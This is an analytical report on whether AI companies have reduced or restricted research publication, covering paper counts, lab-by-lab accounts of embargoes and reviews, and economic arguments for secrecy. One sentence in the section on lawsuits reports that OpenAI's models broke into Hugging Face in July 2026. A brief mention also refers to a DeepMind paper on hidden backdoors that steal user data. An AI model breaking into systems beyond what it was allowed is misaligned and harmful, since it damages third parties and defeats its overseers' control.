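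*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives a narrower count, broken down by company but not by year. The researchers searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for technical papers that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse, and added such papers from arXiv if the first author worked at one of the three companies. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024.

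| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1 |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
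| Controlling AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 |

The total is far below the 383 company papers that Strauss and colleagues classified as safety and reliability research, mostly because Delaney and colleagues use a stricter definition. They exclude work on bias and policy, and they cover three companies instead of five over a shorter period. The two studies are not independent, because Strauss and colleagues included the Anthropic and OpenAI papers that Delaney and colleagues had gathered. An omission in the earlier collection could therefore carry over into the later one.

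Errors can easily distort small counts like these. Delaney and colleagues corrected their first version because faulty code had excluded relevant arXiv papers. The corrected report lists 19 interpretability papers, but the same section still gives Anthropic's share as "12 out of the 17", perhaps a leftover from the earlier version.

A count of zero papers on a subject is hard to interpret, because the company may have done no work on it or may have done some without publishing it. Delaney and colleagues think the second possibility is especially likely for robustness, where publishing a defence can help attackers get around it. Publishing interpretability research carries less of this risk. The mix of subjects in published papers may therefore differ quite a lot from the mix of research inside the companies, even if the total number of papers has been rising.

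### Fewer papers without more secrecy

If Google DeepMind did publish less in 2024, either it released a smaller share of its finished research (*p* fell) or it finished less research of the kind that becomes a paper (*R* fell). Strauss and colleagues mention both explanations. Journalists had reported that the lab was holding papers back for competitive reasons, and it had also changed from a pure research lab into the home of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

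If a researcher spent 2024 making Gemini cheaper to run and published nothing, managers may have withheld a discovery, or the researcher may have been too busy to write it up. Delaney and colleagues list the second among the mundane reasons for unpublished work, because writing a paper takes time and a company may not want to bother. A rival hoping to read about the discovery can't tell which happened, and only the first would be evidence of a stricter policy.

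Staff departures could also explain a drop in publications, since a lab that loses productive authors will publish less whatever its policy. Fortune (2026) reported an analysis by the data company Zeki Data in which OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining in the market for AI talent while Google DeepMind and, to some extent, Meta were losing ground. However, the analysis appeared in August 2026, so it is weak evidence about a drop two years earlier. Departures could also be a result of reduced publishing, if researchers who care about publishing leave a lab that makes it difficult.

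Following the same people over time would test this. If researchers who stayed at Google DeepMind from 2022 to 2024 each published fewer papers, departures cannot explain the fall. If researchers who left for a university returned to their old publication rate, restrictions or product work at the lab would be the likelier cause.

### The evidence for each lab

No lab-by-lab count of publications extends past March 2025. Later counts will need to list OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts separately. They will also not show changes in what documents contain. For example, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) found that several of the largest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now come without parameter counts or dataset sizes.

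In the table, "moderate" means the evidence is probably right about the direction of the change but could be wrong about its size. "Weak" means a flaw in the data could explain the entire apparent change. "Unknown" means there is no usable count by year, so output may still have changed. The capability column uses counts of generative AI papers or of all AI papers, since none of these studies counts capability research separately.

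| Lab | Fall in capability research | Fall in safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Moderate for a fall relative to universities in 2024, weak for a fall in absolute numbers | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Weak, since three universities also declined in the same data | Unknown |
| Meta | Unknown, since the main count probably misses most of its papers | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Unknown, with about a dozen papers a year of all kinds and no notable decline reported | Unknown |
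| Anthropic | Unknown, for the same reasons as OpenAI | Unknown |
| Companies as a whole | Strong evidence against a fall in numbers up to 2025, moderate evidence of a falling share | Moderate evidence of a rise in alignment and evaluation papers up to early 2025 |

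## How labs delay, edit and block papers

Publication counts can show that a lab released fewer papers, but only people inside the company know why. Most of what outsiders have learned comes from current and former employees who talked to journalists anonymously. Reporters have also seen some internal messages, and a few people have spoken on the record. Many articles on the subject repeat a handful of newspaper reports, so five articles about one rule may all depend on the same few sources.

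### Five forms of withholding

Research can fail to reach outsiders, in whole or in part, in five ways.

| Form | What happens inside the lab | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Managers hold a finished paper for a time | A paper that looks old when it appears |
| Removal of details | The authors cut methods, results or criticism before release | Gaps in the method, but usually not softened wording |
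| Refusal | Reviewers turn the paper down | Nothing, unless someone talks |
| Work never written up | The researchers move on to the next task | Nothing, or a product that uses the result |
| Not asking | Researchers expect a refusal, so they never submit the paper or never start the project | Nothing, and the lab may have no record either |

A delayed paper may contain signs of its age. If a paper posted in October compares a method only with models that were current in March, its authors may have finished it in the spring. They may also have been slow writers, so one paper proves little. But someone could measure the gap between the newest model tested and the posting date for hundreds of papers. If that gap grew by several months at one lab and stayed the same at universities, an embargo would be a likely cause. (An embargo also moves some papers into the next year's count.)

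Readers can spot missing details by comparing a document with older ones, as with the GPT-4 and GPT-3 reports. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI told Albergotti in 2024 that big technology companies still published many papers, but that they were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked. Changes of tone are much harder to detect. If a manager asks the authors to soften a criticism before they first post the paper, outsiders have no earlier version to compare it with.

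A company can truthfully deny blocking research if its researchers have stopped submitting the papers that its reviewers would refuse. Suppose a lab's staff produce 40 publishable results a year. In the first year they submit all 40, and the reviewers refuse 10. By the third year they know the rules and submit only the 30 that will pass. The reviewers then refuse none, but outsiders still miss 10 papers a year.

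Researchers can also learn a lab's publication rules without reading a written policy. Albergotti asked the chief executive of a major AI company, whom he did not name, whether it planned to publish papers on its discoveries, and the executive "looked at me like I was crazy". Staff at a company like that would probably not spend months preparing a paper to find out whether they could publish it.

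### Google's rules before 2025

Well before ChatGPT, Google was editing papers for reasons other than protecting trade secrets. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) described a new "sensitive topics" review, in addition to the company's standard check of papers. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. The evidence is unusually good for this subject because the reporters had internal communications and webpages as well as interviews with researchers involved. Google declined to comment.

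Review could begin before a paper was written. According to internal webpages that Dave and Dastin of Reuters saw, researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing certain topics, including analysing faces or sentiment and sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. The reason given on one page was that "seemingly inoffensive projects" could raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. The reporters could not date that page, but three current employees said the policy began in June 2020.

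A researcher who has to talk to lawyers and publicists before starting a project may well choose another one, and nobody would record that as a refusal. The policy may therefore have affected many more papers than the three Reuters identified, though the documents don't show how many.

Google's next reported rule concerned competition. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff early that year that papers would have to wait until the company had turned the work into products. The Post cited two anonymous people familiar with the meeting, and the technology news site Slashdot quoted its report.

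A rule of this kind has no fixed end date. Read strictly, it would permanently block any paper whose method never went into a product. Negative results and pure theory would be especially likely to go unpublished. But Google remained among the companies with the most AI papers from 2022 to 2024, far more than it could have tied to products, so it must have applied the rule to a limited set of papers or enforced it loosely.

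### The embargo at Google DeepMind

The most detailed account of a lab's publication rules appeared in the Financial Times in April 2025 and drew on interviews with seven anonymous current and former research scientists at Google DeepMind. They said tougher vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish, according to the passage reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

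Two people said that researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or papers that made Gemini look bad compared with other models. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

The new rules also included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. According to *Gemini Above All*, a summary by the technology site ITdaily, papers waited up to six months, so the delay may have varied. Neither Slashdot nor ITdaily defines "strategic". Because foundation models are now such a common subject, a broad definition could cover a large part of the lab's output.

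In AI, six months can be long enough for a company to release a new model that uses the method in a delayed paper, and for competitors to release new models of their own, though it is a short wait by the standards of academic journals. Competitors can still learn how the method works when the paper comes out, which they can't do if the lab blocks the paper entirely.

DeepMind also blocked some papers completely, including comparisons that were unflattering to Gemini, according to the same report. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the lab held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which power ChatGPT. ITdaily reports that it did so for fear of appearing "hostile". These decisions are harder to assess than the embargo because nobody outside the lab has seen the papers. Reviewers may have rejected good papers because they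 embarrassed Google, or they may have rejected papers because the work was poor. The researchers who wrote them are not neutral judges of their quality.

If the accounts are right, the blocked papers were not all capability research. A test that shows Gemini doing worse than a competitor, or a study of how to attack ChatGPT, would normally count as evaluation or safety work. Strauss and colleagues found that companies were publishing more papers in this broad area, but a lab can publish more evaluations every year and still withhold the least flattering ones.

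DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shared a lot of research, according to ITdaily. Joshua Berkowitz's summary of the report on his personal blog adds that DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year, and that the changes helped researchers avoid wasted effort by making clear early on which work they could publish. The company's acknowledgement means that the existence of a stricter policy is well supported, but the claims about blocked papers still depend on anonymous accounts.

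The figure of hundreds of papers is believable, given the count by Strauss and colleagues. It also doesn't conflict with the seven scientists' account, because a lab can publish hundreds of papers and still withhold the few dozen that competitors most want. Avoiding wasted effort also leaves the lab with fewer refusals to report, because many researchers will never write a paper if they know from the start that they can't publish it.

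Several outlets covered the story within days, but they repeated the Financial Times and added no independent evidence about the rules. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) added a named critic, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian start-up. She said it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, so readily under the new rules. Abildgaard has no inside knowledge of the policy, and AlphaFold is an odd example because a protein predictor reveals little about Gemini. The anonymous researcher's example of the transformer is better, since that paper helped a competitor.

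Google DeepMind still publishes research. Its *Publications* page lists eight items dated between 28 July and 29 November 2026, including a paper on the EmbeddingGemma 2 model and one on hidden backdoors that could steal data from other users of a model. But the company describes the list as a selection, so it can't be used to check the claim about hundreds of papers or to estimate how many the lab held back.

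### Google DeepMind's reorganisation in 2026

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing its own analysis of staff changes and people familiar with them, that DeepMind had dissolved the team behind AlphaFold, its best-known scientific work. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis had shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the system. According to a summary in Chinese, 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), most of the original authors had moved to other teams over the previous year, and nearly a quarter of those who had worked full-time at DeepMind had left the company.

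This claim is better supported than the claim about the embargo. DeepMind confirmed that the staff had moved, some to projects built around Gemini and others to enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Pushmeet Kohli, the vice president who leads its science work, said on the record that DeepMind had spent nine years building each project around one scientific challenge with a clear goal, but was now concentrating on Gemini-powered systems that could help scientists with research and eventually automate parts of it.

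The timing of the moves is less certain. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that, according to a DeepMind spokesperson, many of them happened more than a year earlier. That would put them in the first half of 2025 or before, around the time of the report on the embargo.

None of this shows that DeepMind blocked papers about proteins. AlphaFold's public database and prediction server stayed online, and outside researchers had already reproduced and extended much of the work. John Moult, a biologist who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold dominated in 2020, told Randolph that the decision was "not surprising" because the team had largely done what it set out to do.

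It could still reduce the number of papers. A team with one scientific goal has an obvious paper to write when it succeeds, whereas a team that improves Gemini every few months moves from one release to the next. Earlier in 2026, Jumper and his colleague Jonas Adler moved to Code Strike, a Google team that was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding. Both researchers have since joined Anthropic. Scientists who made this kind of move also went from biology, where the embargo probably mattered little, to generative AI, the field it was written for.

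Researchers may also have had less time to write. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, spoke to three current DeepMind engineers and one former employee, all anonymous. One of the engineers described working 60-hour weeks for a long time to catch up with competitors. One engineer's account is weak evidence about a whole lab, but useful results can easily go unwritten under that kind of pressure, even if no manager objects to a paper.

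In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting directly to Google's chief executive, and Dean left the company. Three engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Nolan does not report any change to the publication rules. The reorganisation could affect who makes the final decision on a paper, but it is too recent, and the accounts of it conflict too much, to say whether it has.

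### OpenAI's economic research

WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings from its economic research team, including on how many jobs AI might replace. It also reported that at least two employees had left over the issue, including the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September.

In a farewell message, Cunningham described a conflict between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". The complaint has a name attached, but WIRED got the message from anonymous sources, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Anonymous sources also claimed more broadly that OpenAI preferred to publish good news, such as a finding that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Cunningham now works on evaluating AI models at the non-profit METR. His staff page there,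 *Tom Cunningham*, confirms his earlier job and says that he co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT. So the team was publishing, and the complaint was about which findings it could publish.

WIRED also saw a Slack message that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote after Cunningham left. Kwon wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that it was more than a research institution because it was putting AI into the world. For this reason, he wrote, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes." The message is the strongest evidence in the dispute, since it has a named author and a reporter read it. But Kwon could have meant either that OpenAI should fix problems as well as describe them, or that it should be slower to describe problems it hasn't fixed.

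OpenAI spokesperson Rob Friedlander rejected the accusation. He said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024, and that the team's analysis covered disruption as well as benefits. But a company with a bigger research team can still publish selectively. If six of ten studies found job losses and the company published only the other four, readers would get the wrong idea about jobs even if all four were sound.

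Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* repeats WIRED's report that Chatterji answers to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whose background is in political damage control. This gives some reason for concern, because an executive responsible for the company's reputation would have an obvious interest in what the economists publish. That is a possible motive, but neither Gizmodo nor eWeek identifies a study that OpenAI refused to release.

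Miles Brundage's earlier departure from OpenAI provides better evidence about review at the company. Brundage, who had co-written OpenAI's 2019 report on the staged release of GPT-2, left in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gives "more freedom to publish" as one reason, alongside a wish for independence and for work on issues that affect the whole industry. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he says OpenAI's outputs are "reviewed from so many different angles" that it has become hard to publish on every topic he cares about.

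Brundage is a named insider writing about his own experience, so his account doesn't rely on an anonymous source. He did not describe a ban, but a paper that needs approval from many people can take so long, or lose so much in the process, that its author gives up. He still called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work, which makes him more credible than someone with only complaints.

When Brundage left, OpenAI disbanded the team he led, which advised on how ready the company and the world were for very capable AI. Most of the staff went to other teams, and the company moved the economists separately, according to Fortune (2024). Such a reorganisation can interrupt research without anyone rejecting a paper.

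OpenAI has since brought in more outside economists. It lists three professors who work part-time with its economic research team, three visiting graduate students, and a first group of 19 researchers in a programme called the Economic Research Exchange. Exchange researchers pursue their own projects with the team's support, and OpenAI describes the work as "independent inquiry". Academics have jobs and reputations outside the company, so they should find it easier than employees to publish a finding that OpenAI dislikes.

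How much easier depends on the terms. OpenAI selects the projects, and a researcher who needs its data or support may hesitate to upset it. The list of participants does not show whether the company can review, delay or stop a paper. A useful test will be whether the Exchange produces any studies with bad news about AI and jobs, though a lack of them would be hard to interpret without knowing what the projects set out to measure.

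OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers in October 2026 in a dispute over the handling of sensitive information.

### Extra review at Meta's FAIR

In early 2024 Albergotti called Meta the "lone outlier" among the big AI companies because it still made its research public. Its Fundamental AI Research lab, FAIR, had done so since Yann LeCun co-founded it in 2013. In autumn 2025 The Information reported that Meta had added another review of FAIR's research before publication.

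Two anonymous people told The Information about Meta's new review. Six said that some members of FAIR saw it as restricting their freedom to share research. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* cites all six as sources for the review itself, which makes the evidence for it look stronger than it was in The Information's report.

heise's *FAIR* quotes an unnamed Meta spokesperson as replying that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". The denial and the report can both be true, because an extra review can add weeks or lead to cuts without preventing publication. It can also make some researchers decide that a minor paper isn't worth the trouble. Outsiders can therefore learn something about refusals from the statement, but little about delay, removed details or papers that nobody submitted.

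Two of The Information's sources said LeCun was so bothered that he talked in September about resigning as FAIR's chief scientist. In November he told colleagues in a memo obtained by Bloomberg that he would leave Meta at the end of the year and start a company (*Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup*, 2025).

LeCun's departure is not proof that the rule was severe. The Decoder reports that he was also unhappy about Meta's appointment of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of its new superintelligence group. He had his own research to pursue, on systems that learn how the physical world works from video and spatial data, and had long doubted that language models would lead to human-level AI.

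Other changes at Meta probably affected its research output more than the new review did. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta cut about 600 positions from its AI division in October 2025. It also quoted several anonymous former employees who described FAIR as "dying a slow death" while Meta put commercial teams first. According to The Information, Meta had also pushed FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research. If FAIR publishes fewer papers in 2026 than in 2024, the new review will be only one of several possible causes, since a lab with fewer researchers would publish less even without it.

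### Anthropic's separate treatment of safety and capability research

Anthropic has described its approach more openly than the others. In February 2024 it told Albergotti that it was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back capability findings for competitive reasons. Albergotti paraphrased the statement and did not say who made it. In the same article, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark separately warned that without public investment in computing, a few organisations would end up with "a bunch of insights that are hard to publish".

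Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic follows its policy, even though a policy that covers all safety research should be easier to judge than DeepMind's embargo on "strategic" papers. They can see the studies Anthropic releases on its website, but they don't know how many others it has finished.

The policy also requires someone to decide which research counts as safety. Some research, such as work on training with human feedback, serves both safety and capabilities, and Albergotti does not report how Anthropic classifies it. If Anthropic withheld such a paper as capability research, it would still be keeping its promise, and a competitor or an outside safety researcher would have no way to learn that the paper existed.

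Anthropic also looks more open than OpenAI about the economic harm AI could do. eWeek contrasts the two, noting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much office work. These warnings are only weak evidence of what an economist at Anthropic could publish, because a chief executive can give them in an interview without releasing data or going through the review that an employee's paper would face.

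## Reasons for publishing and for withholding

Writing a paper takes months of researchers' time, and publishing it shows competitors how something works, so a company needs something in return. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 164 studies and identifies five benefits: access to outside knowledge, recruiting, reputation, support for patents and help with selling products. Most of the company-level studies cover a single industry, often pharmaceuticals, biotechnology or chemicals, and AI labs differ from drug companies in ways that weaken several of these benefits.

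### What a lab gains from publishing

In 1990 the economist Nathan Rosenberg asked why private firms pay for basic research, since its results are uncertain and hard to keep from others. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, part of his answer was that established firms can wait years for a return. This describes Google better before ChatGPT than after. He also argued that a firm may have to take part in a research community to keep up with it. Rotolo and colleagues call this an "admission ticket" because scientists share data and early findings with people who share theirs.

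Rosenberg was explaining why firms do research, not why they publish it, so Rotolo and colleagues left his article out of their review. His argument supports publishing only if outsiders shut out firms that don't publish. In AI they mostly can't, because preprints are free to read. OpenAI built GPT-4 on other people's published work while revealing little of its own. A lab that doesn't publish still misses the tips and early results that researchers exchange privately, but it loses less as rival companies do more of the best work and don't share it either.

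The recruiting argument is that good scientists want to publish, so a lab that lets them can hire better people or pay them less. There is decent evidence that scientists value publishing. Scott Stern's 2004 study of biologists looking for jobs, which Rotolo and colleagues describe, found that more science-oriented employers paid lower wages. Sauermann and Roach found in 2014 that firms probably have to pay extra if they restrict publishing, especially to people who trained at top institutions or consider themselves unusually able. AI labs compete hard to hire such people.

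A rich company can pay researchers more to accept limits on publishing, and how much more depends on what other employers offer. If one lab bans papers and its competitors allow them, its researchers can move to a competitor. If all the leading labs restrict papers, a researcher who wants to publish may have to give up a lab's salary and computing power for a university job. So as more labs restrict publishing, recruiting puts less pressure on each lab to allow it. Miles Brundage left OpenAI partly over publishing, but one departure is little evidence of how many researchers stay.

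Publishing can also get outsiders to improve a company's methods for free. This worked for the transformer, which thousands of people could test and modify on ordinary hardware. It works less well for a method that is useful only in a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, because few outsiders can try it, and those who can are mostly competitors.

Reputation is a stronger reason to publish when a company's products are hard to judge. Investors and customers can take peer review as a sign that independent experts found the work credible, and Rotolo and colleagues cite evidence that publishing raises a firm's market value. A chatbot maker has less need for this because people can easily try the product themselves. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the most common reason researchers gave for expecting labs to release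 their models was pressure from investors and the need for revenue. A lab can satisfy investors and earn revenue by selling access to a model without explaining how it works.

In the drug industry, papers help persuade regulators. Rotolo and colleagues cite a study by Sternitzke that found an average of about 19 publications and 23 patents for each new drug the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1999 and 2004. Governments have not given AI papers a similar role. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord relies on safety controls and audits, and an auditor can inspect a company without reading a published paper.

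Labs still want officials to trust them, which gives them a reason to publish safety research, particularly when the results are reassuring. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince investors that they are growing fast and governments that their models are not too dangerous.

### Patents and secrecy

If patents protected AI methods well, a lab could publish a method and still stop competitors from using it. In April 2025 a US appeals court made one kind of AI patent harder to get when it ruled in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* that a company can't patent the use of generic machine learning on a new kind of data. The patents in that case covered scheduling events and drawing up television network maps. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the court did not consider repeated training inventive, because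 all machine learning involves it.

This ruling is weaker evidence for secrecy than it first appears. *“Do it on AI” claims are Abstract Ideas* (Crouch, 2025) quotes the judges limiting their decision to patents that disclose no improvement to the machine learning model itself. Frontier labs most want to protect methods that do improve the model, and some of these may well qualify for patents.

Enforcing patents is probably the bigger problem. A competitor that copies a patented training method does so inside its own data centre, so the patent's owner sees only the improved chatbot. The patent application also has to describe the method, which helps competitors copy it. A lab that keeps its method secret gets no legal monopoly, but it avoids giving competitors a public description to copy from.

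Companies may also publish a method to stop others from patenting it, which keeps them free to use it themselves. Merck did this in 1994 by releasing data on human gene sequences that others might have patented. Rotolo and colleagues found that researchers had tested this motive less than any of the others. It is unlikely to matter much to a lab that thinks AI patents are hard to enforce, since a competitor's patent would be little threat.

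### When competitors use a company's research

*Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) tested the basic commercial argument for withholding. It found that companies produce more research when they use it in their own inventions, and less when their rivals use it.

The working-paper version, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, starts with two competing firms, only one of which does research. That firm's payoff is

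$$v_0=\Pi_0(d_0,d_1)-\phi(r_0;\lambda)\,d_0-\gamma r_0$$

Here $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the amounts of innovation by the firm and its rival, and $\Pi_0$ is the firm's profit from selling products. The firm does an amount of research $r_0$ at a cost of $\gamma$ per unit. Research lowers $\phi$, the cost of each unit of innovation, and does so more if the firm is good at using its own results ($\lambda$). It also lowers the rival's costs, depending on how easily the rival can learn from it ($\theta$). The firm does research up to the point where

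$$\frac{\partial \Pi_0}{\partial d_1}\frac{\partial d_1}{\partial r_0}-d_0\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial r_0}-\gamma=0$$

The first term is the profit the firm loses because its research helps the rival innovate. The second is what it saves on its own innovation, and the third is the cost of the research. If the rival gets better at learning from the firm, the first term becomes more negative and the firm does less research. (This can fail if the two firms change their own plans in response to each other, so Arora and colleagues needed data to settle it.)

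The first term depends on how much profit Google loses when a competitor improves. In 2017 a better language model at another company cost Google very little, but after ChatGPT one could threaten its search business. Google might therefore have become more secretive even if its papers were no easier to copy than before.

Arora and colleagues collected about 800,000 publications and the patents of 3,807 listed US companies from 1980 to 2015. They counted citations to a company's papers as internal use if they came from its own patents and as rival use if they came from another company's, with more weight for companies that sold similar products. Comparing each company with itself over time, they found that when its papers received 10% more rival citations, it published about 0.7% fewer papers.

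That comparison probably understates the effect. When a field becomes promising, a company does more research in it and its rivals also patent more, which makes rival citations look less harmful. To correct for this, Arora and colleagues used changes in tax credits that made research cheaper for the rivals without making the field more promising. The estimated drop then doubled to about 1.4%. They still did not claim to have proved cause and effect.

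Arora and colleagues found that companies were worth less on the stock market when rivals' patents cited more of their research, and worth more when their own patents did. About two citations from a company's own patents were enough to offset three from rivals' patents. This is evidence against the argument that companies publish mainly for reputation. If they did, citations from rivals should raise their value by confirming that the work is good.

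In their working paper, Arora and colleagues attribute about half the decline in corporate publishing over the period to rivals' growing use of the research. That share looks too high, because they seem to have multiplied their elasticity of −0.146 by a 350% rise in rival citations to get −51%, a method that only works for small changes. A 350% rise multiplies citations by 4.5, and $4.5^{-0.146}$ is about 0.80, so the predicted fall in publications is closer to 20%, compared with an actual fall of about 60% in publications relative to sales.

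These results are a better guide to the direction of the effect at frontier labs than to its size. The data end in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, and cover manufacturers that held patents. A lab that learns from a competitor's paper and keeps the resulting method secret creates no patent citation. Arora and colleagues also assume that companies normally publish their research, so a company that wants to help its rivals less has to do less research. An AI lab can instead do the research and keep it secret. This preserves most of the benefit in the second term of the equation while reducing the loss in the first, so competition could reduce a lab's publications much more than its research.

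Companies in the same data were worth more when their rivals published more, and less when their rivals patented more. Every lab would therefore like the others to publish while it keeps its own methods secret. Rotolo and colleagues describe one way to sustain openness, which is for companies to temporarily stop sharing with those that don't share back. This is difficult in AI because anyone can read a paper once it is posted.

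### Lawsuits and embarrassment

A company may also withhold research that would not help competitors. If it publishes a study showing that its product harms people, it creates a dated record that it knew about the harm, which regulators, journalists and anyone suing the company can use. Google's "sensitive topics" review shows that at least one company has weighed these risks.

A company gains much less from silence about a problem once people outside the company know about it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following month OpenAI admitted in a report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The admission may have exposed the company to legal risk, but the break-in was already public and saying nothing would have looked worse.

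Even an unpublished study carries some legal risk for the company, because a court can order the company to hand over internal documents. A cautious lawyer might prefer that nobody did the study. Legal risk can therefore reduce both the amount of research a lab does on harms and the share it publishes.

### The safety argument for secrecy

The safety argument applies even to a lab with no commercial interest in secrecy. It depends on three claims:

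- Other people could not soon discover the same thing themselves.
- Publishing it would help people cause harm more than it would help others prevent it.
- The lab can actually keep it secret.

One argument for withholding is that publishing ways to make models more capable helps competitors catch up, which makes everyone move faster and leaves less time for safety work. In Gan's economic model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to use for making models more capable. The first to reach very advanced AI is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. When the labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common limit.

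In Gan's model, labs would also slow to the 69-month pace if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so none would have a reason to rush. Arora and colleagues found a similar incentive in their data, where companies did less research when rivals could use it. Someone who thinks the research is dangerous would welcome this effect, though it would trouble an economist worried about innovation.

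Gan's figures describe an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. The result also depends on labs sharing everything immediately, and Gan points out that real labs publish late, keep some findings private and have foreign rivals who can read what they publish. In the scenario, the labs take about 15 months to get halfway and only 3 more to finish, so a paper written at the halfway point and embargoed for six months would come out after the race was over. A lab that publishes while the others stay silent also helps them and gets nothing back. The model therefore supports an agreement among all labs to share, but not one lab publishing alone.

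Another argument for withholding research is that people could misuse it. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared people would use the model to automate spam. This argument is more convincing for detailed instructions that someone could quickly use to cause harm than for general findings about how models behave.

The main objection to withholding research is that secrecy hides dangers as well as limiting their spread. If a lab discovers that a common training method makes models deceptive and tells nobody, other labs will keep using it. Outsiders also can't find mistakes in work they haven't seen, so a lab that wrongly concludes its model is safe loses the people most likely to notice the error.

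*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a compromise based on the drug industry. Drug companies keep their manufacturing processes private but publish their trial plans and data on side effects. An AI lab could similarly publish the evidence for a safety claim without revealing how it built the model. For more sensitive work, it could announce that a result exists, explain why it is withholding the details, and release them later. The compromise works well if the evidence is separate from the dangerous part, but the evidence for some discoveries is itself a set of dangerous instructions.

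### The cryptography statement of December 2026

In a joint statement that both companies posted on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and consulted the US government on what to disclose and when.

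The labs did disclose that the weaknesses are mathematical and don't affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public. Both labs now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Anthropic's behaviour five months earlier makes a safety motive more believable. In July, the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic withheld an attack on cryptography that people rely on, even though publishing it would have been a more impressive advertisement for its models.

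The case for withholding the method is strong because an attacker would need it, while defenders can protect themselves without it by switching to the new standards. Defenders would still benefit from knowing which algorithms are weak so that they could replace those first, since a hospital with a hundred old systems, for example, can't replace them all at once.

The discovery is much less likely to stay secret for long. Two labs made it separately in recent months, so a third probably can too, and others now know from the announcement that there is something to find. The labs noted that American companies are not the only ones doing this research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses, but it also means withholding the method can only delay others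 from finding it. How useful that delay is depends on how quickly everyone else switches.

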